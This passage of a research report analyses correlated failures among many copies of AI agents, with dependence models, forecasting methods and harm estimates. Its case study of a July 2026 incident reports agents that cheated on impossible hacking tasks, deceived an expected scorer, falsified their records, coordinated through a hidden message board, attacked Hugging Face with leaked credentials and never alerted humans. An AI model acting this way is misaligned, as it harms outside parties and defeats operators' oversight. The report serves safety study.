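| 1,000 or more | Practically never | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 5,000 or more | Practically never | Practically never | 0.04% | 0.03% |
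| 9,000 or more | Practically never | Practically never | 0.0008% | 0.03% |

The beta-factor model predicts days with at least 1,000 incidents only about a sixth as often as the common-trigger model, though it may look like the most pessimistic choice because every joint failure it allows involves every copy. It also gives the same probability for 1,000 failures as for 10,000, so it is useless for deciding how large an incident to prepare for.

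Nuclear engineers have more detailed models, such as the alpha-factor model described in PTC's documentation, in which one parameter is the probability that exactly two components fail together, another that exactly three do, and so on. This is manageable for four pumps, but 10,000 copies would need thousands of parameters. An analyst could instead use one parameter for each of a few broad ranges, such as 10 to 100 copies failing together and 100 to 1,000.

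The models agree much better about small groups, which matter when several copies check the same piece of work. Beaumaster and Schrater measure this kind of protection with an effective number of observers,

ln(chance that all are wrong) / ln(p̄),

which is the number of independent observers that would all be wrong equally rarely. Despite the similar name, it is not the effective number of runs, which measures how much information a test provides. For players who had received a hint in the researchers' Hanabi experiment, three copies of GPT-5.4-mini were worth 1.64 independent observers, and three copies of Claude Opus 5.5 were worth 1.11. With p̄ at 0.1% and ρ at 0.32, three copies are worth about 1.3 under the common-trigger and beta-binomial models and 1.2 under the beta-factor model. For ten copies, the figures are 2.2, 1.6 and 1.2. Pairs and triples of copies are therefore a poor guide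 to which model is right for large groups.

### Bounds that assume nothing about dependence

If the analyst knows the average misbehavior rate but not the dependence, the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds give the full range of possibilities. For n copies with the same rate p̄,

0 ≤ chance that all misbehave ≤ p̄,

max(0, 1 − n p̄) ≤ chance that none misbehave ≤ 1 − p̄.

For the 10,000 copies, the chance that all misbehave on the same day is between 0 and 0.1%. The chance of a day without incidents is between 0 and 99.9%, a range too wide to be much use to the operator. Bhardwaj and colleagues found the same weakness in chains of agents. If four agents each succeed 75% of the time, the guaranteed minimum chance that all four succeed is zero.

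A related bound, which follows from Markov's inequality, is more useful for intermediate counts:

chance that at least k copies misbehave ≤ n p̄ / k.

If a deployment averages 10 incidents a day, at most 1% of days can have 1,000 or more, because a larger share would by itself push the average above 10. By the same reasoning, at most 0.26% of days can have 3,900 or more. In the shared-trigger deployment, just under 0.2% of days do, so it is close to the worst case that an average rate of 0.1% allows.

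These limits are only as accurate as the estimate of p̄. If the developer's only evidence is the clean test of 30 contexts, and ρ is 0.32, p̄ could be as high as 3.3%. Up to 8% of days, or about 30 days a year, could then have 4,000 or more incidents. Someone who treated the 3,000 runs as independent would conclude that at most one day in 400 could have that many.

A reliable value of ρ tightens the bounds without committing the analyst to a model. The average daily count is μ = n p̄, and its variance is σ² = n p̄(1 − p̄)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. By Cantelli's inequality, for any k above μ,

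chance that at least k copies misbehave ≤ σ² / (σ² + (k − μ)²).

This lowers the limit for 3,900 incidents from 0.26% to 0.21%, and the limit for all 10,000 from 0.1% to 0.032%. The beta-factor model reaches the 0.032% limit exactly. For 1,000 incidents, the simpler limit of 1% is still lower.

Bhardwaj and colleagues developed a more general version of this approach. They measure how often each agent succeeds and how often pairs and larger groups succeed together, with a margin of error around each figure. A computer then searches the joint probability distributions that fit those measurements for the one with the lowest chance that every agent succeeds. In a test on 717 missions, four copies of Mistral Small all succeeded 53% of the time. With data on single agents and pairs, the method could guarantee only 25%, and adding data on groups of three raised this to 41%. The number of unknowns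 doubles with each added agent, which makes the search impractical for large groups, such as a chain of fifty. If the copies were interchangeable, the search would be easier because only the number that fail would matter, leaving n + 1 unknowns for n copies.

Bhardwaj and colleagues proved that more data can worsen the results of an approach many analysts would prefer, which is to fit a model of the dependence and report its estimate with a margin of error. They demonstrated this with the two three-component cases from the previous section, which can't be distinguished using data on pairs. All three components succeed 39.2% of the time in the first case and 33.0% in the second. The researchers fitted a common reliability model, the one-factor Gaussian copula, in which each component has a hidden score that combines a shared random part with an individual one, and succeeds if its score passes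 a cutoff. Fitted to the single and pair rates, the model gives 39.2% for both cases, which is right for the first and too high for the second.

They then simulated 200 data sets from the second case at each of four sizes and calculated a 95% lower bound from the fitted model for each data set. The bound should be at or below the true value about 95% of the time. It was at or below the true value in 36% of simulations with 250 missions, 7% with 500, 3% with 1,000, and 1% with 2,000. When the model was correct, this figure was 94% to 96% at every size. The bound from the search over all possible joint probabilities was at or below the true value in every simulation.

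The failure occurs because more data shrinks the margin of error but not the gap of 6.2 percentage points between the model and the truth. The margin is proportional to 1/√n, so four times as many missions cut it in half. Once the margin is smaller than the gap, the bound is almost always too optimistic, and the narrower margin makes it look more trustworthy. An operator makes a similar mistake by fitting a model that assumes independent failures to a year without a trigger day, though the mistake will become clear when a trigger day eventually occurs.

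Beaumaster and Schrater proved a more general limit. Suppose that acting on a model's judgments helps when they are all right and hurts when they are all wrong, and that the harm depends on more than k of them being wrong together. Two models can then have identical error rates for every group of up to k judgments, even though one does net good and the other net harm. Estimating the risk that thousands of copies fail at once therefore requires assumptions about large groups, or a worst-case bound, even with excellent data on pairs.

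### Forecasting rare, high-risk contexts

The largest failures come from contexts with unusually high misbehavior rates, and a test may not include any of them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to estimate the rates of such contexts from the rate p(c) of each context in the test. They call p(c) the elicitation probability. After a single run, a context with a rate of one in a million looks the same as a perfectly safe one, but its rate is still informative if the developer can measure it.

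The method has four steps:

1. Estimate p(c) for each of several hundred test contexts, by repeated sampling or by reading off the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful output.
2. Convert each rate to a score, −log(−log p(c)).
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot them against the logarithm of the share of contexts that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to shares too small for the test to contain.

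If the line holds, each tenfold increase in the number of contexts multiplies the logarithm of the highest expected rate by the same factor. Suppose the worst context in 100 has a rate of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a rate of 10⁻⁴. The exponent goes from −6 to −4, so the factor is two-thirds. Multiplying the exponent by two-thirds for each further tenfold increase gives a rate of 0.2% for the worst context in 10,000, 1.7% for the worst in 100,000 and 6.5% for the worst in a million.

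Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several Claude models from 2024. Their forecasts of the rate in the worst context were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 contexts to 90,000. The method underestimated the rate in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

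Another of their experiments more closely resembles many copies running under shared instructions. They generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability that any system prompt would produce were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points when no prompt in the test had pushed the probability above 50%. The researchers caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behavior in open-ended work.

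Jones and colleagues also calculate an aggregate risk, the chance that at least one run in a deployment goes wrong. They find that it can be high even when no single context is very dangerous. This calculation assumes that each run gets its own context, so it doesn't show how many copies will fail together. That depends on how many different *shared* contexts the copies will encounter.

When copies share a context, they have fewer chances to meet a bad one, but a bad one affects them all. With the numbers above, if 10,000 copies each get a separate context every day for a year, they meet 3.65 million contexts. The extended line gives the worst of these a rate of about 11%, but only one copy meets it. If all the copies share one context that changes daily, they meet only 365 contexts in a year. The worst of those has a rate of about 0.002%, so less than one incident is expected even with all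 10,000 copies exposed. Over ten years of daily changes, the worst shared context would have a rate of about 0.07% and cause about 6 or 7 incidents in a day.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test, and drew the test and deployment contexts from the same source. They note that real users may change their behavior, and that a line fitted to ten points is sensitive to which contexts happened to be in the test.

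Measuring p(c) directly takes many samples, and several later papers try to reduce the number. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely tokens, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random samples per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. To avoid so much sampling, the researchers altered the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, sampled from that, and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the version that produced it. The average weight, counting harmless answers as zero, estimates the original model's rate of harmful answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

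Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording of a request could change how often it led to misbehavior by several orders of magnitude. Copies given slightly different versions of the same instructions may therefore misbehave at very different rates, so a forecast based on one exact wording could greatly overstate or understate how many will fail at once.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, start many answers from the original model instead of making an unsafe version. They periodically move computing power to the partial answers that look most likely to end in the rare event, using signals from inside the model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives a scoring rule for comparing such methods. The rule lets the user penalize estimates that are too low, which can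 hide a real failure, differently from estimates that are too high, which waste effort on false alarms. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts further methods from statistical physics and computational chemistry.

More efficient sampling doesn't help if the test contains no context of the dangerous kind. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the line fitted by Jones and colleagues then describes only the ordinary contexts, and its forecast can be far too low. Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven language models on real user messages marked as toxic and measured the probability that each model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, by a factor of about 60 in one example chosen to illustrate a large error.

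The forecast would fail in the same way for the shared-trigger deployment. A test of 100 daily snapshots has an 82% chance of missing the trigger. If it missed the trigger, every snapshot would have a rate of about 0.02%. However many days the operator considered, extending that pattern would predict about 2 incidents on the worst day, compared with the 4,000 that would occur on a trigger day.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a set of tasks into a small test group and a large deployment group, forecast the highest risks in the deployment group from the test group, and adjust the model to reduce the error. The adjustment only lowers a task's risk, so the model can't become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared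 error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 and lowered the worst risks. In a simulated maze with rare traps, it cut the error by a factor of 14. The method can respond only to the kinds of task in the training set, so it would still miss a trigger that nobody has thought to include.

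## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as a test case

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone on its own task, and nobody had told any of them to attack another company. Each agent was a copy of one of two OpenAI models. Many of the copies shared a trigger and also had a channel for influencing one another, so an analyst has to work out how much the trigger and the channel each contributed.

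METR investigated the agents' behavior with Redwood Research, another independent research organization. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August.

### How the attack developed

OpenAI's agents had been leaving messages for one another since May. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach. It guessed that another agent might have the file, so it left a note requesting it. The note was in Artifactory, the store from which OpenAI's agents download software packages. Other agents found such notes the next day and began to add their own. In late June, agents taking the ExploitGym hacking test used the store as a message board again, and their heavy traffic knocked it offline on 4 July. OpenAI switched to a new, empty store on 6 July, which erased the messages. It allowed experiments to restart the next day.

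Each ExploitGym task gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability, which the agent must use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible because the vulnerability does not allow a break-in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with budgets large enough to run for days.

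One of these agents discovered that it could create directories in the store's cache. Seven hours later, it concluded that its task was impossible. At about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, it created a directory whose name was a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages in the same way. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through this message board.

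Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. METR understands that the agents could have submitted these flags and received a perfect score. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym, and they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended vulnerability. OpenAI wasn't running this check, but hundreds of agents set out to deceive the scorer they expected.

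Some agents hoped that Hugging Face held records of other ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to read data from a Hugging Face server. A second agent did the same and posted the method. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. By that afternoon, about 60% of the board's messages and files concerned Hugging Face.

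At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Because so many runs ended early, the final count doesn't show how far the attack would have spread.

### Several rates from one incident

OpenAI withheld the exact number of agents it launched. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of the total. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined. The table shows how much the participation rate depends on which agents are counted.

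| Group | Number of agents | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All agents launched | At least 20,000 | At most 3.5% |
| All agents that used the board | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| On the board at least four hours before the attack | 533 | Over 90% |
| All other agents that used the board | About 670 | 25–33% |

The last row was calculated by subtraction. It probably includes both agents that stopped before the attack and agents that arrived during it, most of which joined it quickly.

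A misbehavior rate applies only to a stated mix of contexts, so neither 3.5% nor 90% is the models' misbehavior rate. The 3.5% covers agents with solvable tasks, agents whose runs ended early, and agents that never looked inside the cache. The figure might have been close to zero if OpenAI had removed the impossible tasks, and much higher if it had given every agent an impossible task and several days to work on it.

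The 3.5% also counts only one kind of misbehavior. It excludes agents that cheated on their own and agents that used the board but left Hugging Face alone. If communicating through the board counts as the misbehavior, the rate is up to 6%. Cheating may have been even more common. METR estimated from a sample that over 90% of the cache entries that weren't messages came from agents cheating on hacking tasks, but this doesn't establish how many agents were responsible.

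The 90% figure describes only agents that had already found the board, kept running and stayed for hours among others who were trying to cheat. They also read many of the same messages on the same morning, so their decisions were far from independent. If ρ were 0.32, as in the earlier example of 10,000 copies, 533 runs would carry about as much information as three independent ones. For estimating how often a group of agents turns to an attack, the whole incident is a single observation.

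The agents also all failed to warn a human. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for any attempt to do so and found none, though three to six agents considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of raising the alarm, the chance of them all staying silent would have been about 1 in 170,000. An operator who counted on one copy to report another would have had no protection here.

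### Impossible tasks and trained habits

The impossible tasks are the clearest common cause. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These tasks are 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Part of that gap is expected, since an agent that can solve its task has less reason to ask for help and finishes sooner.

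The creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible. That would be about 270 to 360 tasks, well above the 198 that no model has solved. Either the estimate is too high, or models have obtained some flags without using the intended vulnerability.

Most agents that faced an impossible task didn't join the attack. If OpenAI spread 20,000 agents evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 of them had an unsolved one. Even if every attacker came from that group, only 16% of it took part, and the share would be lower if OpenAI launched more agents. An impossible task made an agent more likely to look for a way to cheat, but wasn't enough on its own to produce an attack. Time was another factor, since OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to end up on the board.

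Training was another common cause of the copies' misbehavior. The research model behind most of the activity had trained during the period when agents were using the earlier message boards. OpenAI's review found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a hidden program found a way to read the original and copied it into its answer. The agent was rewarded for this, which reinforced the habit.

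OpenAI's switch to an empty store is a rough test of whether these common causes were enough to produce a message board. The switch erased the old messages but left the tasks and the trained habits in place. Agents were communicating through the new store within about 20 hours of the first recorded run. They did so twice, by different methods, and the agent that founded the main board didn't know about the other channel. No old messages survived to give them the idea, so contact with earlier agents wasn't necessary. The test can't separate the effect of the tasks from that of the training.

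Agents continued to have the same ideas independently after the board existed. On 9 July, one of them created a mailbox, a directory where others could leave it messages, but no other agent used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. A few agents that shared its task adopted its version. Eight hours after that, another agent examined a mailbox and decided to copy the design. An analyst who saw only the growing number of mailboxes would probably have attributed them all to imitation.

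### What the message board changed

The posted method fits the timing of the attack much better than the tasks or the weights do. The tasks and weights had been the same for days, so they can't explain why hundreds of agents turned to Hugging Face on the morning of 11 July. Agents began joining rapidly about an hour and a half after the discovery, and the busiest hour for joining came two hours later. Hundreds of isolated copies would have been very unlikely to find the same weakness in the same company that morning.

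Another technique, which let agents falsify parts of their own records, shows how much posting could help a technique spread. At least three agents seem to have found such a technique on their own, but few others took it up. On 9 July, another agent posted a version with everything needed to reuse it. At least 30 agents had succeeded by the end of that day, and METR eventually found 96 transcripts with clear evidence of falsification. METR isn't sure why the earlier discoveries didn't spread, and some of its timestamps may be wrong.

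The board seems to have given agents a means to an end they already had. METR used AI to label the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each:

- 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it.
- 89 wanted solutions or records of other runs.
- 25 were following an assignment from another agent.
- 21 wanted to help their peers.

In their experiments, Papadopoulos and colleagues planted self-spreading ideas that had to give an agent a new belief or goal. On the board, an agent with an impossible task only had to believe that Hugging Face might help it pass. A credible post could therefore persuade agents much faster than those experiments suggest.

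Some agents did respond to pressure. Others persuaded one agent to end its run early, with a very large budget left, in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. Another agent recognized that the attack was outside the scope of its task and reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It cited both the shared trigger, an impossible task, and the behavior of its peers, so a tally that assigned each attacker a single cause would misrepresent it.

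Similarity between copies may also have made the board more effective. Its messages were terse strings of capital letters and underscores, yet agents often understood them at once. METR suggests this may be because the agents were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. If so, having the same weights made the copies easier for one another to influence, as well as giving them similar habits.

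### Who found the board

The board's early growth supports Anderson's point that agents mostly found it because they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board had 53 agents posting after three hours but only 76 after six. If each new user had kept bringing in others at the same rate, growth would have sped up. Instead it slowed, as it would if most of the agents searching the cache had already found the board. Many more arrived after OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July. The slowdown isn't conclusive, because growth through recruitment would also slow in a small group as it ran out of agents to recruit.

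Selection can explain why the board held so many agents that were willing to cheat, but not why they changed targets. The 533 agents had all been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and most were working on something else. This group did not change, so a change in who was on the board can't account for the rise in attackers.

The most plausible account therefore needs all three explanations. Impossible tasks and habits from training led many copies to search for a way to cheat, and those that searched in the right place found the board. Messages there then led them to the same target at the same time. OpenAI similarly cites impossible tasks, the models' persistence, and messages that drew agents away from their goals. Neither investigation measured how much each cause contributed. The evidence for spread is strongest for the timing and choice of target, and much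 weaker for how many agents would have misbehaved in some other way without the board.

### More than one model

About 95% of the attackers were copies of the research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and never intended to release. The other 5% or so were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells to the public, running here without its usual safeguards against hacking. An analyst who measured correlation only between copies of the same model would therefore have missed the dependence between the two models.

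The research model was more involved in the attack than Sol. OpenAI searched for transcripts that mentioned the board and gave METR 1,074 from the research model and 122 from Sol. Sol supplied about 10% of the agents in contact with the board but only about 5% of the attackers. On these rounded figures, roughly 60% of the research model's copies on the board joined the attack, compared with 30% of Sol's. Differences in budget or arrival time could explain the gap. People outside OpenAI also can't compare the two models' overall rates without knowing how many copies of each it launched.

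On 19 July, after most of the original agents had stopped, OpenAI was running a separate test of a third model, another unreleased one. Copies of this model found material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access. Misbehavior can therefore pass from one model to another through what copies leave behind. All three models came from one company, so the incident is weak evidence about whether agents from different companies would influence one another as easily.

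### Runs that would separate the explanations

OpenAI could distinguish among the three explanations by repeating the test in a sealed environment with an imitation of Hugging Face. Each comparison in the table changes one condition and randomly assigns agents to the two versions.

| Compare | To measure |
|---|---|
| Impossible tasks with repaired ones, each agent having a private store | The effect of the trigger on isolated copies |
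| Private stores with a shared store | The total effect of contact |
| Agents shown the board with similar agents not shown it, whether or not they were searching | The effect of the board without selection |
| A fixed copy of the board with a live one | The effect of replies and assignments |
| The board with and without the posted attack method | The effect of that message |

The runs with private stores would be the most informative, because neither report gives a misbehavior rate for isolated agents on the same tasks. If 0.1% of isolated agents attacked an outside company, contact would account for nearly all of the 3.5%. If 3% did, contact would have mainly determined which company the agents attacked and when.

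The researchers could test for selection more precisely by using saved transcripts to restart many copies of an agent from just before it found the board, half with the board and half without. They could also show the board to copies that had never searched for a way to cheat. If these copies joined the attack about as often as the searchers who saw the board, the board could draw in almost any copy. If only the searchers joined, selection would explain much of the 90%.

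The researchers would need many separate boards, because each board provides only one observation, however many agents use it. Twenty boards of 50 agents each would provide twenty observations. Even if no agent on any of them attacked anyone, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of boards with an attack would be 14%.

Tests with small boards could also miss the problem. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of discovering a method that all the others will then copy. A board of 50 agents would find it about 5% of the time, but a board of 1,200 would about 70% of the time. The test therefore has to include some groups as large as those in the real deployment.

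It may not be possible to repeat the incident exactly. OpenAI deactivated the research model afterward and removed its own researchers' access to it, and METR was never able to run it. GPT-5.6 Sol is still available, but it accounted for only a small part of the attack. OpenAI has since built an evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. The published results compare different instructions and safeguards, and the same evaluation could compare private stores with a shared one.

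### A smaller incident at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a smaller incident in July 2026. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and agents had some contact with each other through public code repositories. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI described the AISI incident as separate from its own. The 122 runs are unrelated to the 122 Sol transcripts that METR reviewed.

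The total number of runs in AISI's test is known, and 8.2% of them included an unsanctioned action. That is higher than the 3.5% of OpenAI's agents that attacked Hugging Face, even though the AISI incident was far less serious. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because AISI counted any unsanctioned action and the 3.5% covers only one attack. Even so, the average rate is again a poor guide to joint failure, since nothing in AISI's test resembled the way OpenAI's agents converged on a single target.

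The 19 unsanctioned actions were clustered in 10 runs. If they had fallen on runs at random, they would have affected about 18. This clustering is within runs, so it may only mean that an agent that broke one rule was likely to break another. It isn't evidence that one run influenced the next. To measure any such influence, AISI would have to compare runs that could reach the repositories with runs that couldn't.

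The weaker channel may have kept AISI's incident small, since contact through scattered public repositories is probably harder to establish than contact through one store that every agent uses. But the difference between the incidents could also come from the number of agents, since OpenAI ran over a hundred times as many, or from the tests' tasks, models and budgets, which may have differed.

### Limits of the investigation

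The lack of a comparison group is the biggest gap for a diagnosis. METR had no direct access to OpenAI's data and relied on transcripts that OpenAI supplied. Nearly all of these came from OpenAI's search for agents that had used the board, so METR couldn't study the tens of thousands that hadn't. It therefore can't compare what board users did, and the reasons they gave, with how agents given the same tasks behaved without the board. The users' stated reasons are also imperfect evidence of cause, since an agent may not mention everything that influenced it.

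METR's records of the group it studied were close to complete. It picked 100 messages at random and identified the agent that sent each one in 99 cases. At its second visit to OpenAI, its transcripts had covered only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. METR estimates that its final set captured a little over 90% of activity on the main board. The agents also communicated elsewhere, but METR believes they sent only a small minority of the relevant messages there.

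The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. These copies made errors, and the investigators took some time to notice that one had missed a large amount of data. The copies also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and one analysis failed to make clear that an agent had been malicious and deceptive. The investigators found no instance of Sol lying to them, but they weren't confident that they would have caught a lie.

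Sol had taken part in the attack, so the investigation used some copies of the model to judge others. Any blind spot in Sol's weights could have affected both the behavior and the investigation's account of it. This matters most for the figures that depend on Sol's judgment, including the estimate of 700 attackers, the share of the 533 that joined, and the reasons given by the 100. METR didn't have time to check the labels for those reasons carefully, and it notes that some agents counted as joining may have taken part only briefly.

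The order of events is less certain than the exact times suggest. METR had to estimate when most actions took place from the times when an agent happened to see a clock. In a test on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. A few were off by hours, mostly where there were few clock readings nearby. The estimates are accurate enough to establish that the rush to Hugging Face came after the method was posted, but they may not show which of two agents had an idea first.

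OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under review as 7 to 13 July. METR's account starts on 26 June, but nearly all its data come from 7 July or later. The scope excluded how the behavior arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern, so the evidence about training comes from OpenAI alone. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. METR said that, apart from what the report noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

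OpenAI was still investigating while METR worked, and METR substantially revised its report after each return visit. The figures in both reports therefore reflect what was known in late August 2026, and later work could change them.

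## Judging how much worse a joint failure is than scattered ones

Two deployments with the same misbehavior rate can do very different amounts of harm, because 4,000 incidents in one day may be more or less harmful than 4,000 spread over a year. An analyst therefore needs to estimate how much harm each daily number of incidents would do, as well as how often it will occur.

### How harm grows with the count

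In the simplest case, harm is proportional to the number of incidents, so correlation doesn't change the average harm. For example, if each misbehaving copy sends one customer a wrong invoice, and every invoice costs the same to correct, the total cost of a given number of errors is the same whether or not they arrive together.

Harm grows faster than the number of incidents when they have to wait for the same repairer or can combine with each other. Suppose k incidents start at once and one engineer repairs them one at a time, taking an hour for each. The first lasts one hour and the last lasts k hours, so customers experience k(k + 1)/2 hours of faults in total. Ten incidents cause 55 hours of faults, and 4,000 cause about 8 million. Harm grows in a similar way if any two bad code changes can combine to open a security hole, because k changes contain k(k − 1)/2 pairs.

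In both cases, harm grows roughly with the square of the count. The average of a squared count is the count's variance plus the square of its mean. In the earlier example, 10,000 copies average 10 incidents a day. If they fail independently, the average harm is 10 + 100, or about 110 units a day. With the shared trigger, one day in 500 has about 4,000 incidents. Those days add 0.002 × 4,000², or 32,000 units, to the daily average, and ordinary days add about 6. The misbehavior rate is the same, but the average harm is about 290 times as large.

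The table gives the average daily harm for this example under five assumptions.

| Units of harm | Independent copies | Shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| One per incident | 10 | 10 |
| The square of the daily count | 110 | 32,000 |
| One for each day with any incident | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| One for each day with more than 50 incidents | Practically 0 | 0.002 |
| One for each incident after the first 50 in a day | Practically 0 | 7.9 |

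The result depends heavily on how fast harm grows with the count. If harm is proportional to the count to the power 1.5 instead of 2, the shared trigger multiplies average harm by about 16 instead of 290. Few operators will have measured this exponent, so it is safer to report the result for several values.

Under a square law, the average harm depends only on the misbehavior rate and the pairwise correlation, ρ. The common-trigger, beta-binomial and beta-factor models therefore all give about 32,000 units, although they predict different frequencies for 5,000 copies failing together. Even a ρ of 0.01 would raise the average from 110 to about 1,100. If harm grew with the cube of the count, the average would also depend on the choice of model. It would be about 128 million units a day under the common-trigger model and about 320 million under the beta-factor model.

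When harm depends on crossing a threshold, correlation can make it more or less likely. Suppose a security team can handle a limited number of incidents a day, and each day over the limit costs the company a fixed amount. If the team can handle five, independent copies overwhelm it on 93% of days, compared with 1.9% under the shared trigger. If it can handle 50, independent copies practically never overwhelm it, while the shared trigger does so on one day in 500. In this example, correlation makes days over the limit rarer when the limit is below about 20 incidents and more common when it is higher.

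### When shared failures do less harm

The same reversal occurs with two components that, like the two judgments compared earlier, each fail 20% of the time. If a system needs both components, it fails 36% of the time when they fail independently and 20% of the time when they always fail together. If it needs only one, always failing together raises its failure rate from 4% to 20%.

With more components, the harm from sharing becomes proportionally much larger than the benefit. If ten such components must all work, sharing cuts the failure rate from 89% to 20%, a factor of about 4.5. If any one of the ten can do the job alone, sharing raises the failure rate from one in ten million to 20%, a factor of about two million.

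Beaumaster and Schrater proved a general rule that shared errors reduce the expected harm when earlier errors make each further error less damaging, and increase it when earlier errors make each further error more damaging. If harm is plotted against the number of misbehaving copies, the curve flattens in the first case and steepens in the second. If 4,000 copies leak the same password, the leaks after the first add little harm. If 4,000 copies each disable a different server, the last few may bring down a service that had survived the loss of the others. The rule doesn't cover a threshold curve, which is flat, then jumps, then is flat again, so the analyst has to calculate each such case.

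One system can suffer both kinds of damage. In Beaumaster and Schrater's Hanabi games, a team mostly loses its critical cards when every observer misreads the player holding them, so shared errors are worse. But in a version where the team has only one life, a single misreading can end the game. Beaumaster and Schrater had predicted that shared errors would help overall in that version, but they found that the two effects canceled out.

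Shared failures are usually worse than scattered ones for safeguards, because developers layer safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) points out that the success of this strategy, called defense in depth, depends on how correlated the layers' failures are. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a real failure of a shared safeguard. Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on these chats for eleven months. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the company's August 2026 report on catastrophic risk, the cause was a label marking the contractors' traffic as internal. Adding more filters would not have helped if they all obeyed the same label.

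An analyst can estimate part of the harm curve by inserting errors into recorded runs. Beaumaster and Schrater's deployment test uses this method to measure the damage from single errors and pairs of errors, then combines it with how often a model's errors occur together. On one set of predictions that the test had not been designed around, it approved significantly harmful deployments in one of 20 trials, while a rule based on accuracy approved them in 17. But a test that measures only single errors and pairs would miss harm that begins when a thousand copies fail together, so the operator of a large deployment would also have to rehearse large failures.

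### Acting together

Copies can fail at the same time without coordinating. For example, a bad system prompt might make 4,000 copies delete files without any of them knowing about the others. Copies that do coordinate can also pool what they learn and divide up the work, which may let them do things that none could do alone.

Suppose an attack has three steps, and each copy has an independent 10% chance of working out each step. A copy working alone has a 0.1% chance of completing the attack, so the chance that at least one of 100 isolated copies succeeds is about 10%. If the copies share their discoveries, only one of them needs to solve each step, and the chance rises above 99.9%. Sharing doesn't help if the copies are so similar that each step is solvable by all of them or by none, and the chance is then 0.1% with or without it. Sharing is most useful when the copies have searched different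 places or had different luck.

In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic tested what coordination adds. According to *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a reader's summary, the researchers gave 45 agents a forum where they could communicate. Anderson reproduces a comparison from this research between a coordinated group looking for software vulnerabilities and independent agents that each searched a different section of the code. The two approaches found similar numbers of vulnerabilities for the same number of tokens.

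Each independent agent in that test had its own section, so the result suggests that communication added little once someone had divided up the work. It doesn't show how a coordinated group compares with isolated copies that choose for themselves where to look. Those copies would probably search some sections many times and others not at all.

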